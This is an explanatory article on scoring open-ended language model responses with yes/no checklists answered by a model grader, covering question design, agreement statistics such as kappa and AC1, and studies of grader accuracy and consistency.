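# Checklist scoring of open-ended language model responses: yes/no questions answered by a model grader

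## What is a checklist score, and why use one when a prompt has no right answer?

A checklist score measures how good a language model's response is. An evaluator writes several yes/no questions about the response, worded so that yes means better. A second language model, the grader, answers each question, and the score is the share of yes answers. Evaluators use this method for open-ended prompts, such as requests for an email, a summary or advice, because these have no single right answer that a program could compare the response with.

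Take the prompt "Write an email telling a customer that their order will arrive two weeks late." Suppose the model under test produces this response:

> Dear Ms Okafor, I am sorry to tell you that your order will arrive two weeks later than we promised. If you would rather not wait, reply to this email and we will change or cancel the order. Thank you for your patience.

A checklist of six questions might give these verdicts, each with the grader's short reason:

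| Question | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the email state the two-week delay? | Yes | The first sentence gives it. |
| Does it apologise? | Yes | It opens with "I am sorry". |
| Does it give a reason for the delay? | No | No cause appears anywhere. |
| Does it say what the customer can do next? | Yes | The customer can reply to change or cancel. |
| If it offers compensation, does it say how to claim it? | N/A | The email offers none. |
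| Does it stay courteous? | Yes | The wording is polite throughout. |

N/A (Not Applicable) means the question's condition never arose. The yes rate excludes that question, so the email's rate is 80%, or four Yes verdicts out of five. The one No verdict also shows what the email lacks.

### Why there is no ready metric

The older automatic approach compares a response with a human-written reference text. Its best-known metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short word sequences the two texts share. This can misjudge the email. "Sorry, your parcel is running a fortnight behind" shares almost no words with "Your order will arrive two weeks late", yet it gives the same news. Adding "not" before "arrive" barely changes the overlap but makes the message false.

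*Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes a machine-written summary of a news story about the footballer Harry Kane. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many single words it shares with a reference summary, was 0.44 out of 1. Human experts, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, gave it 1.00 for fluency and 0.00 for coherence, and a single overlap score could not have shown both.

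The pattern holds over larger samples. Zhong and colleagues tested three versions of ROUGE on SummEval, a standard collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and found average rank correlations with those ratings between 0.165 and 0.205. A correlation of 1 would mean that ROUGE and the human raters put the summaries in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.17 for one version of ROUGE on SummEval and 0.24 on Topical-Chat, a collection of dialogue responses. BERTScore, which gives some credit to synonyms because it compares learned representations of the words, did little better, at 0.23 and 0.25.

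Word-overlap metrics do sometimes agree with human grades. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, BLEU and ROUGE correlated at about 0.7 with blind human grades on 45 solutions, possibly because good legal solutions have to use similar terms and steps. But 45 is a small sample, and across three larger sets of machine-written solutions in the same benchmark, BLEU's correlation with a language model grader's scores ranged from 0.58 down to 0.13. Overlap might work for a given task, but checking whether it does requires the human grading that the metric was meant to avoid.

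Human grading is expensive. In *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), three experts judged five models' responses to 50 instructions, which took 24 hours and cost $1,416 at $59 an hour. Crowd workers took 36 hours, cost $187.50 and matched the experts' majority verdict 84% of the time. An early version of GPT-4 took an hour, cost $19.40 and matched the experts 89% of the time. These figures cover only a tenth of the benchmark. An evaluator comparing new versions of a model every week would have to pay for the human work each time.

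### Three jobs for a grader

Evaluators usually give a grader one of three tasks. The first is to rate a single response on a scale. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt in which the grader analyzes the response step by step, then scores it from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity".

In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This suits cases where the difference in quality is real but hard to quantify. However, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 comparisons per prompt. The choices may also be inconsistent. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a grader can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Finally, choosing the better of two emails doesn't show whether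 either is good enough to send.

The third task is the checklist. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common set-up for open-ended tasks, in which the grader takes one criterion at a time, writes a short critique and then gives a verdict of true or false. HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, has 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

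### What is wrong with a single rating

Much of the case for checklists rests on problems with single ratings, and Lee and colleagues raise two. First, adjacent scores have no clear boundary, so different graders draw the line between a 3 and a 4 for fluency in different places. Second, a single number doesn't show why a response lost points. If the grader had given the delay email 4 out of 5, nobody could tell whether it lost the point for the absent reason, the lack of compensation or a slightly stiff tone. Qin and colleagues call overall scores opaque for the same reason.

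There is some evidence that model graders use scales badly on open-ended text. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares people and language models on a 0–5 scale, using the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items and not from the raters. The correlation was 0.98 for people and 0.97 for models on the similarity of two sentences, 0.90 and 0.63 on open-ended answers, and 0.93 and 0.57 on summaries. People rated all three consistently on the same scale, so the problem seems to come from combining a scale with a language model and a quality that is hard to define.

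A checklist clearly helps show why a response lost points, since each lost point is tied to a question. It helps less with unclear boundaries between scores. A yes/no question still has one boundary, compared with four on a five-point scale, and that boundary is easy to find for "Does it apologise?" but not for "Does it stay courteous?" *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* says yes/no checks remove ambiguity "at its root", which is too strong. For example, one InFoBench question is whether a questionnaire for hotel guests is helpful, and Qin and colleagues themselves concede that people have trouble agreeing on what "helpful" means.

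Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the answer format by keeping the list of criteria fixed and having the grader answer each one with either true/false or a score from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scores were more repeatable in seven of eight settings. Neither format was consistently more accurate, with accuracy measured by agreement with a majority of three stronger models, not with people. With true/false answers, the grader's written critique supported its verdict more often, also in seven of eight settings. The yes/no format therefore seems to add less than splitting quality into separate criteria does. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) recommends at least three grades (met, partially met, not met), because a pass/fail verdict discards how well the response met each criterion.

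### How to measure agreement

How much a checklist score can be trusted depends heavily on agreement between the grader and a person, between two graders, or between one grader's first and second passes over the same response. Researchers report this agreement with half a dozen statistics, and the same results can look excellent by one and terrible by another.

Percent agreement is the share of questions on which two gradings give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that it can make grading look more reliable than it is. Two graders who answer Yes to nearly every question will agree most of the time, even if neither has read the response.

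Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If the two gradings have Yes rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, verdicts assigned at random at those rates would match with probability $p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. By a widely used convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that the statisticians who proposed these bands admitted they were arbitrary.

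Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more graders. It estimates chance agreement from their pooled verdicts and requires the same number of verdicts on every question. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be computed when some verdicts are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count 3 against 4 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

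Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement, $p_e$, differently. For yes/no verdicts, its $p_e$ is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of Yes verdicts. This is at most 0.5 and approaches zero as the verdicts become more one-sided, whereas kappa's $p_e$ approaches 1.

Rank correlations such as Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$ apply to whole scores, not single verdicts. They measure how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same responses. A grader that scores every response 20 percentage points lower than a person does can still have a perfect correlation of 1, so a high rank correlation is evidence that the grader ranks responses as a person would, but not that its scores match a person's.

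### Why kappa misleads when nearly every verdict is yes

Suppose a grader goes through 100 questions twice. Both passes say Yes to 98 of them, and they disagree once in each direction. Agreement is 98%. Each pass has 99 Yes and 1 No, so kappa's chance agreement is $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.9802$, a hair above what actually happened, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.98 - 0.9802}{1 - 0.9802} \approx -0.01$$

For AC1, chance agreement is $2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0198$, so AC1 is about 0.98. The first row below shows this case, followed by two others with the same 98% agreement.

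| 100 questions, graded twice | Both Yes | Yes, then No | No, then Yes | Both No | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all Yes | 98 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 98% | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Evenly split | 49 | 1 | 1 | 49 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Second pass always says Yes | 98 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Checklists run into this constantly, because capable models satisfy most of what a prompt requests. On InFoBench, even the weakest of six models met 78% of the requirements. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found that the distortion becomes visible once one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total. In their own data, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or communities. Almost all were individual. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1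 was 0.88. (AC1 can exceed the 84% here because that figure fits a count of trials on which all three evaluators agreed, while AC1 works from pairs.)

The same thing happens in work on language models. Two annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) got a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one of them had chosen the most common answer every time. Lee and colleagues reported exact agreement instead of kappa because nearly all the answers were Yes when they had people check the quality of their checklist questions.

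Zec and colleagues conclude that it might always be appropriate to use AC1, which goes too far for checklists. In the first row of the table, the two passes never agree on a No, which matters to an evaluator looking for failures. In the third row, the second pass answers Yes to everything, as a grader that read nothing might, yet AC1 is 0.98. Kappa is more informative there because it is zero. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance rather than correcting kappa. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that the usual labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" do not carry over to AC1, and they suggest reporting two or more statistics together. With yes/no verdicts, it is simpler to report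 the four counts, from which a reader can calculate any of these statistics.

### Early history

The method developed in three steps between 2022 and 2024. UniEval (Zhong and colleagues, 2022) used one yes/no question for each broad quality, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" Its score was the probability that a specially trained model gave to "Yes", divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". InFoBench, in January 2024, split 500 instructions into 2,250 separate requirements and scored a model by the share it met. Three experts evaluated responses to 50 of those instructions. Their judgements of which model had done better agreed more when derived from yes/no answers (Fleiss' kappa of 0.53) than from ratings of 1 to 5 (0.28). However, the experts always gave the ratings first, so they already knew each response when they answered the questions. Later in 2024,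 CheckEval combined the two ideas by breaking each broad quality into many yes/no questions, some written by people and more by a language model, and reporting the share answered yes.

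## How is a prompt turned into yes/no questions?

An evaluator can write one checklist for each quality, such as fluency, and reuse it for every prompt of a task, or write a new checklist for each prompt. A reusable checklist spreads the work over many prompts, but its questions have to be general. "Does it stay courteous?" suits any customer email, whereas "Does it state the two-week delay?" suits only the one in the example. (Many papers call both kinds of checklist rubrics, and their questions criteria.)

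### One checklist for each quality

CheckEval uses reusable checklists, which Lee and colleagues built for two tasks, summarising news stories and continuing a conversation. People did the first part of the work, taking qualities from existing definitions and dividing each into sub-qualities. For summaries, the qualities were coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, and they divided fluency into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. When a language model did this instead, it often strayed from the definitions, for instance by confusing coherence with fluency.

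People also wrote at least one seed question for each sub-quality. The one for grammar is "Are all sentences grammatically correct and free from errors?" They kept the seeds fairly broad because the model used in the next step drifted from the intended meaning when the seeds were very narrow.

GPT-4o expanded the seed questions in two ways. In diversification, it looked for other angles on a sub-quality. For example, a seed about whether all words are spelled correctly led to a question about whether all sentences are complete. In elaboration, it broke a seed into narrower questions, so the same seed led to a question about the spelling of proper nouns. GPT-4o then filtered the whole pool. It was told to keep a question only if a Yes answer meant a better text, the question fitted the definition of its quality, and it did not repeat another question.

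| Task | Seed questions | Added by diversification | Added by elaboration | Removed by filter | Final checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 15 | 35 | 72 | 9 | 113 |
| Conversation | 18 | 31 | 57 | 1 | 105 |

Three people with PhD-level training in computer science checked the questions and found that 93% of the expanded questions for summaries and 96% of those for conversation met the requirements. The figures were lower for the filtered questions, at 81% and 85%, mostly because the filter had left in near-duplicates. The three gave matching answers on only 68% and 63% of the questions. By a rough calculation, people saying Yes independently at such high rates would match about as often, so their check is weak evidence about any individual question. The leftover duplicates did little harm, since the checklist's correlation with human ratings of summaries stayed at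 0.549 when Lee and colleagues removed them by hand.

GPT-4o's two steps, expanding the seed questions and filtering the results, made little difference. Averaged over 12 graders, the correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.48 for the full procedure, 0.48 without the filter and 0.46 without the expansion. For conversation, the correlations were 0.55, 0.54 and 0.53. The seed questions alone did almost as well as a checklist about seven times as long, which suggests that most of the value came from the people who chose the qualities and wrote the seeds. Lee and colleagues did not test the procedure without that human step.

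### One checklist for each prompt

A grader can't use general questions to check what a particular prompt requires. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that graders were better at telling good responses from bad ones when given human-written criteria for the specific prompt than when given coarser criteria or none.

The easiest way to get such a checklist is to ask a language model. A drafting prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has three steps: identify the task and its stated constraints, sketch what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, then write four to seven questions. For the delay email, the first step would identify the format (an email to a customer) and the one stated fact (two weeks late). The second might list an apology, a way to cancel and the risk of burying the bad news. The third would turn these into questions. The drafting prompt in *Rubric Judgments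 Lack Uncertainty* (2026) also requires questions that a response can't satisfy with padding or keywords.

A more elaborate procedure tests the questions on sample responses. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model draft five checklists, then apply each to responses from a strong model and a weak one. They keep the checklist that best separates the two and add questions for requirements it missed. They also remove questions that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive response could satisfy.

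Tkachenko and colleagues compared generated checklists with expert-written ones by using each to rank eight models' responses to every prompt. With GPT-5.1 writing the checklists, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.36 for a single draft and 0.43 after two rounds of additions and removals. This is a modest gain for a lot of extra computation, and they recommend that experts always review the generated checklist.

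### Are expert-written questions better?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of model-written and human-written checklists. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote 2 to 10 yes/no questions without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists, keeping only what both supported. Seven models then tried to pick the better response with no checklist, with a checklist they had written themselves, and with the human-written checklist.

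All seven did best with the human checklist, scoring 22 to 28 percentage points higher than with their own. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, chose correctly 56% of the time with no checklist, 58% with its own and 85% with the human one. On safety prompts, where the right response is often a refusal, its accuracy rose from 25% to 91%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, since the benchmark favours pairs that mislead graders, such as those whose worse response is much longer or better formatted.

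In one prompt where the model-written checklist goes wrong, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written checklist includes a question on whether the response points out the missing rate and asks for it. The model-written questions are about the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that poor model-written questions can be worse than none. That can happen on a given prompt, as with the savings question, but each of the seven models in RubricBench did better on average with its own checklist than without one, by margins that ranged from slight to large.

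One problem with expert-written checklists is the time they take to write. In *Criteria-Eval*, Baziotis describes how Samaya, a company that makes AI tools for financial analysts, had finance professionals write checklists for 3,000 queries. The experts set a cutoff date, use only information published by then, and fix the scope, such as which companies to compare. They then research the answer in filings and earnings transcripts without AI tools, and write one specific statement for each fact a good answer needs. Most queries had around 20 statements. The work took more than 8,000 hours, or over two and a half hours per query.

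Experts also disagree about what belongs on the list. Samaya measured this by writing answers that satisfied everything on one expert's checklist and grading them with another expert's checklist for the same query. The answers scored 29% on average, which is low even considering that Samaya asks for exhaustive lists, which leaves a lot of room for personal choice.

In RubricBench, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of generating checklists and found that 54% to 76% of the questions matched nothing on the human list, a share they call the "hallucination rate". If two experts can differ as much as Samaya's did, many of those questions may be reasonable ones that the annotators didn't write. The accuracy gap is better evidence for the human checklists than the mismatch.

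A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the questions and an expert edit them, looking especially for missing information, impossible requests and cases where the response should refuse. RubricRAG improved a model's drafts by showing it checklists for similar prompts, but the drafts were still worse than checklists written by people.

### Finding requirements the prompt leaves unsaid

People rarely state everything they want. Someone who requests an academic talk about coffee and research productivity probably also wants a compelling opening and a clear takeaway. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) looks for such requirements in advice experts published on the web.

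A language model uses the prompt to write search queries, such as "how to write an engaging talk". It rates the resulting pages for expertise and relevance, keeps the best five for each query and extracts their advice. It then merges the advice across queries, rewrites it as criteria for the prompt and ranks them by relevance. Criteria found this way tend to miss what is explicitly stated in the prompt, so the full system adds criteria that the model wrote without searching.

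Wadhwa and colleagues had people rate how obvious each criterion was (from 0 to 1) and how useful it was for judging a response (from 1 to 3). They also measured what share of the criteria GPT-4o's first responses met.

| Source of criteria | Average number | Obviousness | Usefulness | Met by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting the prompt into its stated requirements | 6 | 0.96 | 2.94 | 79% |
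| Asking a model for a long list | 30 | 0.78 | 2.67 | 65% |
| Web search | 22 | 0.58 | 2.46 | 57% |
| People | 9 | 0.73 | 2.69 | 78% |

The web criteria were the least obvious and the hardest to meet, but people found them the least useful. The models tested could not meet some of them, such as presenting data in charts. On three datasets, the full system used an average of 55 criteria and covered 74% of those that people had written or approved. A model asked for 60 criteria without searching covered 69%. Searching therefore helps a little, though the benefit may be smaller now because the study used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

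### A full example: unsolved medical questions

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) applies per-prompt checklists to 12,553 unanswered biomedical research questions. Because there is no correct answer to compare against, a good response states what the evidence supports and what is still unknown.

For each research question, a strong model drafts five to eight criteria of four types: facts to mention, uncertainties to acknowledge, claims to back with real evidence, and behaviour to avoid. Every checklist needs at least one criterion about uncertainty and one about behaviour to avoid. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. Jeong then freezes the checklist before any grading. This one is for the question of whether treatments that act on the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease:

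| Type | What the response should do | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention | Name better sleep or certain sleep drugs as possible interventions | 3 |
| Mention | Name the position of the protein AQP4 as a target | 2 |
| Acknowledge | Say that no treatment aimed at this system has reached trials for Alzheimer's | 3 |
| Acknowledge | Say that better clearance may not be enough to change the disease | 3 |
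| Back with evidence | Cite real preclinical studies | 2 |
| Avoid | Not claim that such treatments work in people | 3 |
| Avoid | Not invent trial results or citations | 2 |

The grader marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). The score is the weighted average, and a response that scores at least 0.5 counts as solving the question. This threshold can be generous. A response could claim that the treatments work, acknowledge neither uncertainty, and still count as a solution by meeting the other four criteria, which would earn it 9 of the 18 points, a score of exactly 0.5.

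Jeong reports that the rank correlation between model graders was 0.35 when they freely rated a few abstract qualities and 0.82 when they used the checklists. He attributes the increase to freezing the checklists, so that every grader judges the same criteria. But the free ratings also lacked specific criteria, so the comparison can't separate the effect of freezing the criteria from the effect of making them specific. Two graders can also agree with each other and both be wrong if they use the same flawed checklist.

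Jeong has not yet compared the checklist verdicts with those of human experts. In a separate part of the study, where graders judged whether a cited paper supported a claim, two models agreed with a kappa of 0.755. A small check by people who were not medical experts gave kappas of only 0.29 and 0.51.

When the model drafts the criteria, it also sees a model-written reference answer as background. About 74% of the citations in these answers point to papers that don't support the claim. Jeong therefore never grades responses against the reference answers, but their errors could still get into the checklist.

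The resulting scores distinguish between models. On 423 questions that three openly available models all failed, GPT-5.5 solved 59.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 37.8% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 28.8%. Replacing the grader with one from a different model family changed each tested model's rate by at most 4.1 percentage points and left these three in the same order.

### How to word a question

Published guides largely agree on how to word a question. These four rules cover most of what they recommend, with examples for the delay email:

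| Rule | Bad question | Repaired version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One requirement at a time | Does it apologise and say what the customer can do next? | Does it apologise? Does it say what the customer can do next? |
| Answerable from the response | Does it state the correct delay? | Does it state that the order will arrive two weeks late? |
| Specific wording | Does it handle the delay well? | Does it say how to cancel the order? |
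| Yes always means better | Does it blame the customer? | Does it avoid blaming the customer? |

If a question covers more than one criterion, a "no" doesn't show which one the response failed. This mistake is easy to make, and even one of CheckEval's seed questions is whether a response is "friendly, polite, and empathetic".

A question should also contain any fact the grader needs. In Rubricon, the grader sees only the response and one criterion, so it can't determine the "correct" delay. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives the example of replacing "Mentions the capital city of Canada" with a version that names Ottawa. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that the grader should never have to search for the answer, so a question about Nobel Prize winners should list them.

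Vague wording lets bad responses pass. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of a wrong answer that satisfies an underspecified checklist. Under Jeong's drafting rule, a criterion that names a specific mechanism is acceptable, but "Discusses the mechanism well" is not.

If Yes is always the better answer, the evaluator can add up the verdicts. But a response can then satisfy an "avoid" question by saying nothing. A blank response to the Alzheimer's question would earn 5 of the 18 points, so a checklist needs enough questions about what the response should contain.

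A question can follow all four rules and still be bad. The original email checklist includes the question "Does it give a reason for the delay?" The prompt gives no reason, so a model can hardly get a Yes without making one up. This is the same mistake as in the savings example. Replacing the question with "Does it avoid inventing a reason for the delay?" would be better, and would raise the example email's yes rate from 80% to 100%.

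### How many questions, and why the list must stay fixed

If questions are equally weighted, one changed verdict moves a response's score by 20 percentage points on a five-question checklist and by 4 on a 25-question checklist. More questions also cover more requirements. When Gemini 3 Flash used questions randomly selected from RubricBench's human checklists, its accuracy rose from 75% with two questions to 85% with eight.

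But extra questions help only if they are good. Two human-written questions did better than a full model-written checklist, and generating more model-written checklists for each prompt, up to 32, did not steadily improve results. Tkachenko and colleagues advise using the fewest questions that cover the requirements and separate good responses from bad, because each question costs money to grade, takes time to review and adds a chance of error. Five to eight questions seem reasonable for a short task like the email, while a long financial report may well need 20 or more.

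Tkachenko and colleagues would also leave out any item that every current model passes, and *Chasing the Tail* suggests that a model should fail about half the items. Choosing items this way makes sense for ranking or training models, but it makes the yes rate hard to interpret on its own, since a response that meets nearly all of the prompt's requirements might score only 50%.

Every model in a comparison should be scored on the same list, whatever its length. In Wadhwa and colleagues' results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 77% of the criteria that came from splitting the prompt and 51% of those from the web. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, met 76% and 47%. Comparing Llama's 76% with Claude's 51% would put Llama far ahead, even though Claude did better on both sets of criteria.

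It is safest to finish the checklist before seeing any responses from the models under comparison, as RubricBench's annotators did, because questions written afterwards can favour a response their writer already likes. If a procedure like Rubricon's needs sample responses, they should come from other models. If a question proves faulty during grading, the evaluator should fix it for every model and regrade all the responses.

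## How does the grader decide each yes or no, and what are its reasons worth?

Once the checklist is ready, the evaluator puts its questions into a grading prompt along with the response. For one question about the delay email, the prompt might look like this:

```
A language model wrote the email below in answer to a request.

Request: Write an email telling a customer that their order
will arrive two weeks late.

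Email: [full text of the response]

Question: Does the email say what the customer can do next?

Judge this question only. Do not let the email's other
strengths or faults affect your verdict.

The grader first writes a one-sentence reason that points to the relevant words in the email. It then answers "Yes" if the email does what the question describes, "No" if it does not, or "N/A" if the question depends on a condition that does not arise.

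Reply in JSON with two fields, in this order: "reason", "verdict".
```

A good reply would be `{"reason": "The customer can reply to change or cancel the order.", "verdict": "Yes"}`. This is JSON, a standard text format that programs can read, so the evaluator can automatically count the verdicts and catch broken or incomplete replies. The list of permitted verdicts prevents answers such as "mostly".

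Many grading prompts also include rules for borderline cases. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software whose default prompt has instructions to be strict about facts, be flexible about wording, and let a response meet a requirement by implication. Under these rules, "a fortnight" counts as stating the two-week delay, and "we wish we had better news" might pass as an apology. An evaluator who wants an explicit apology has to specify that in the question.

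### HelloBench's template

*HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024) includes the full template used to grade long responses such as stories and reports. The template gives the grader the request, the response and all the checklist questions at once. For each question, the grader returns an identifier, a reason and a score, in that order. Because responses can be very long, the template marks where the response ends and then repeats the instructions.

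The template calls its questions yes/no, but the grader has to answer each with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A score of 0.5 is for a response that meets several requirements but whose evaluation seems "ambiguous or unclear", so it could mean that the response is partly good or that the grader is unsure.

Que and colleagues also tell the grader to be "very very very strict" so that the scores separate models better, but readers can't fairly compare these scores with scores from a milder template.

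### One question per call, or the whole checklist?

An evaluator with six questions can call the grader six times or put all six in one call. Que and colleagues chose one call to save resources. Autorubric makes a separate call for each question, because a grader that answers several together may let one judgement affect another (a halo effect). For example, after noting that the delay email gives no reason, the grader might mark the email down for courtesy too.

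In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements on yes/no questions about whether responses followed instructions. They also tested whether having the grader write a reason before its verdict helped. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the grader's accuracy on questions whose right answer is Yes and its accuracy on questions whose right answer is No. A grader that always answered Yes would score 50%.

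| Grader | Questions per call | Verdict only | Reason, then verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | All | 61% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | All | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | One | 75% | 82% |

Grading each question in a separate call did 7 to 12 points better than grading the whole checklist at once, but the design of the test favours separate calls. Pan and colleagues first had four models grade whole checklists, and kept only the questions on which the models disagreed. The same models then graded each of these questions separately and gave reasons. If they all agreed, their answer became the reference label. If not, two other models read the reasons and decided. Every question in the test is therefore one that at least one model got wrong when grading whole checklists, and the labels come from grading questions separately. Two people checked 160 of the labels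 and agreed with 85% of them.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a fairer test, with human labels and newer graders (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Two of its nine datasets use only yes/no questions, one about students' chemistry answers and the other about medical chatbot replies. When the graders saw the whole checklist instead of one question at a time, their accuracy on these two changed by between −0.9 and +2.2 points. Rao and Callison-Burch class all six comparisons as parity, meaning any real difference is probably under 5 points. But the checklists were short, with about seven questions per chemistry answer and two per medical reply, so the result may not hold for a list of 25.

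The graders made about as many mistakes with either arrangement, but partly on different questions. On the chemistry answers, 7% to 14% of verdicts differed between the two arrangements, compared with 4% to 5% between identical whole-checklist calls repeated on a sample of the answers. Either arrangement seems fine for a short checklist, as long as the evaluator uses the same one for every model.

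Over all nine datasets, separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. For Luna, about 5,000 verdicts cost $1.84 with separate calls and $1.01 without. Rao and Callison-Burch think the cost rises less than the number of requests mostly because the grader has to write about every question either way, and that text accounts for much of the cost.

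A failed request loses more verdicts when it covers a whole checklist. Five failed DeepSeek requests lost 24 verdicts in total. Failures can also distort the score if the software treats them as verdicts. In the run with separate calls, the software recorded three failed requests as unmet requirements.

There is little direct evidence on how strong the halo effect is in model graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring, where graders rate several traits of each essay on a scale. On one set of essays, the median halo correlation was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. The paper finds no credible evidence that models are more prone to the halo effect than trained people, but leaves the question open until someone repeats the comparison.

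### Should the reason come before the verdict?

A language model generates each piece of text based on what comes before it, so a grader's reason can change its verdict only if the grader writes the reason first. A grader that has just quoted "reply to this email and we will change or cancel the order" is more likely to answer correctly that the email says what the customer can do next. If the grader writes "Yes" first, the reason that follows is likely to defend that answer.

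Pan and colleagues found that having the grader write a reason before its verdict raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points, whether it saw one question or all of them. They did not test reasons written after the verdict, but these should improve accuracy little, if at all, because they can't influence the verdict.

Even so, Autorubric's default prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch describe such explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations that can't replace human review. The order probably matters less for graders that reason at length before writing the visible reply, as many current models do. But the short reason in their reply may summarise a decision already made, even if it comes before the verdict.

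Putting the reason first costs almost nothing, so it is a sensible default. It doesn't guarantee that the reason explains the verdict.

### Saying yes to a question and to its opposite

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 graders with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. They counted a grader's answers to a pair as inconsistent if they were both Yes or both No.

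They used 1,000 answers to check for truthfulness, 1,000 texts for toxicity, 1,000 sentences for grammar, and 300 responses for concrete guidance towards a prohibited goal. The grader always wrote a one-sentence reason before its answer. These are the rates of inconsistent pairs for six of the graders:

| Grader | Truthfulness | Prohibited guidance | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
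| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |

Random answers would be inconsistent half the time, so the smallest Llama did worse than guessing. Random variation between runs explains little of the best grader's inconsistency. When GPT-5-mini judged each item three times with identical wording, its answers differed on only 0.8% of items.

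In one of its contradictions, GPT-5 graded a response to a request for a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. It answered Yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, and listed specific design elements. It also answered Yes when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, on the grounds that the description was generic and had no concrete steps. GPT-5 gave each reason before its verdict, and each sounds plausible enough that someone who read only one would have had no cause to doubt it.

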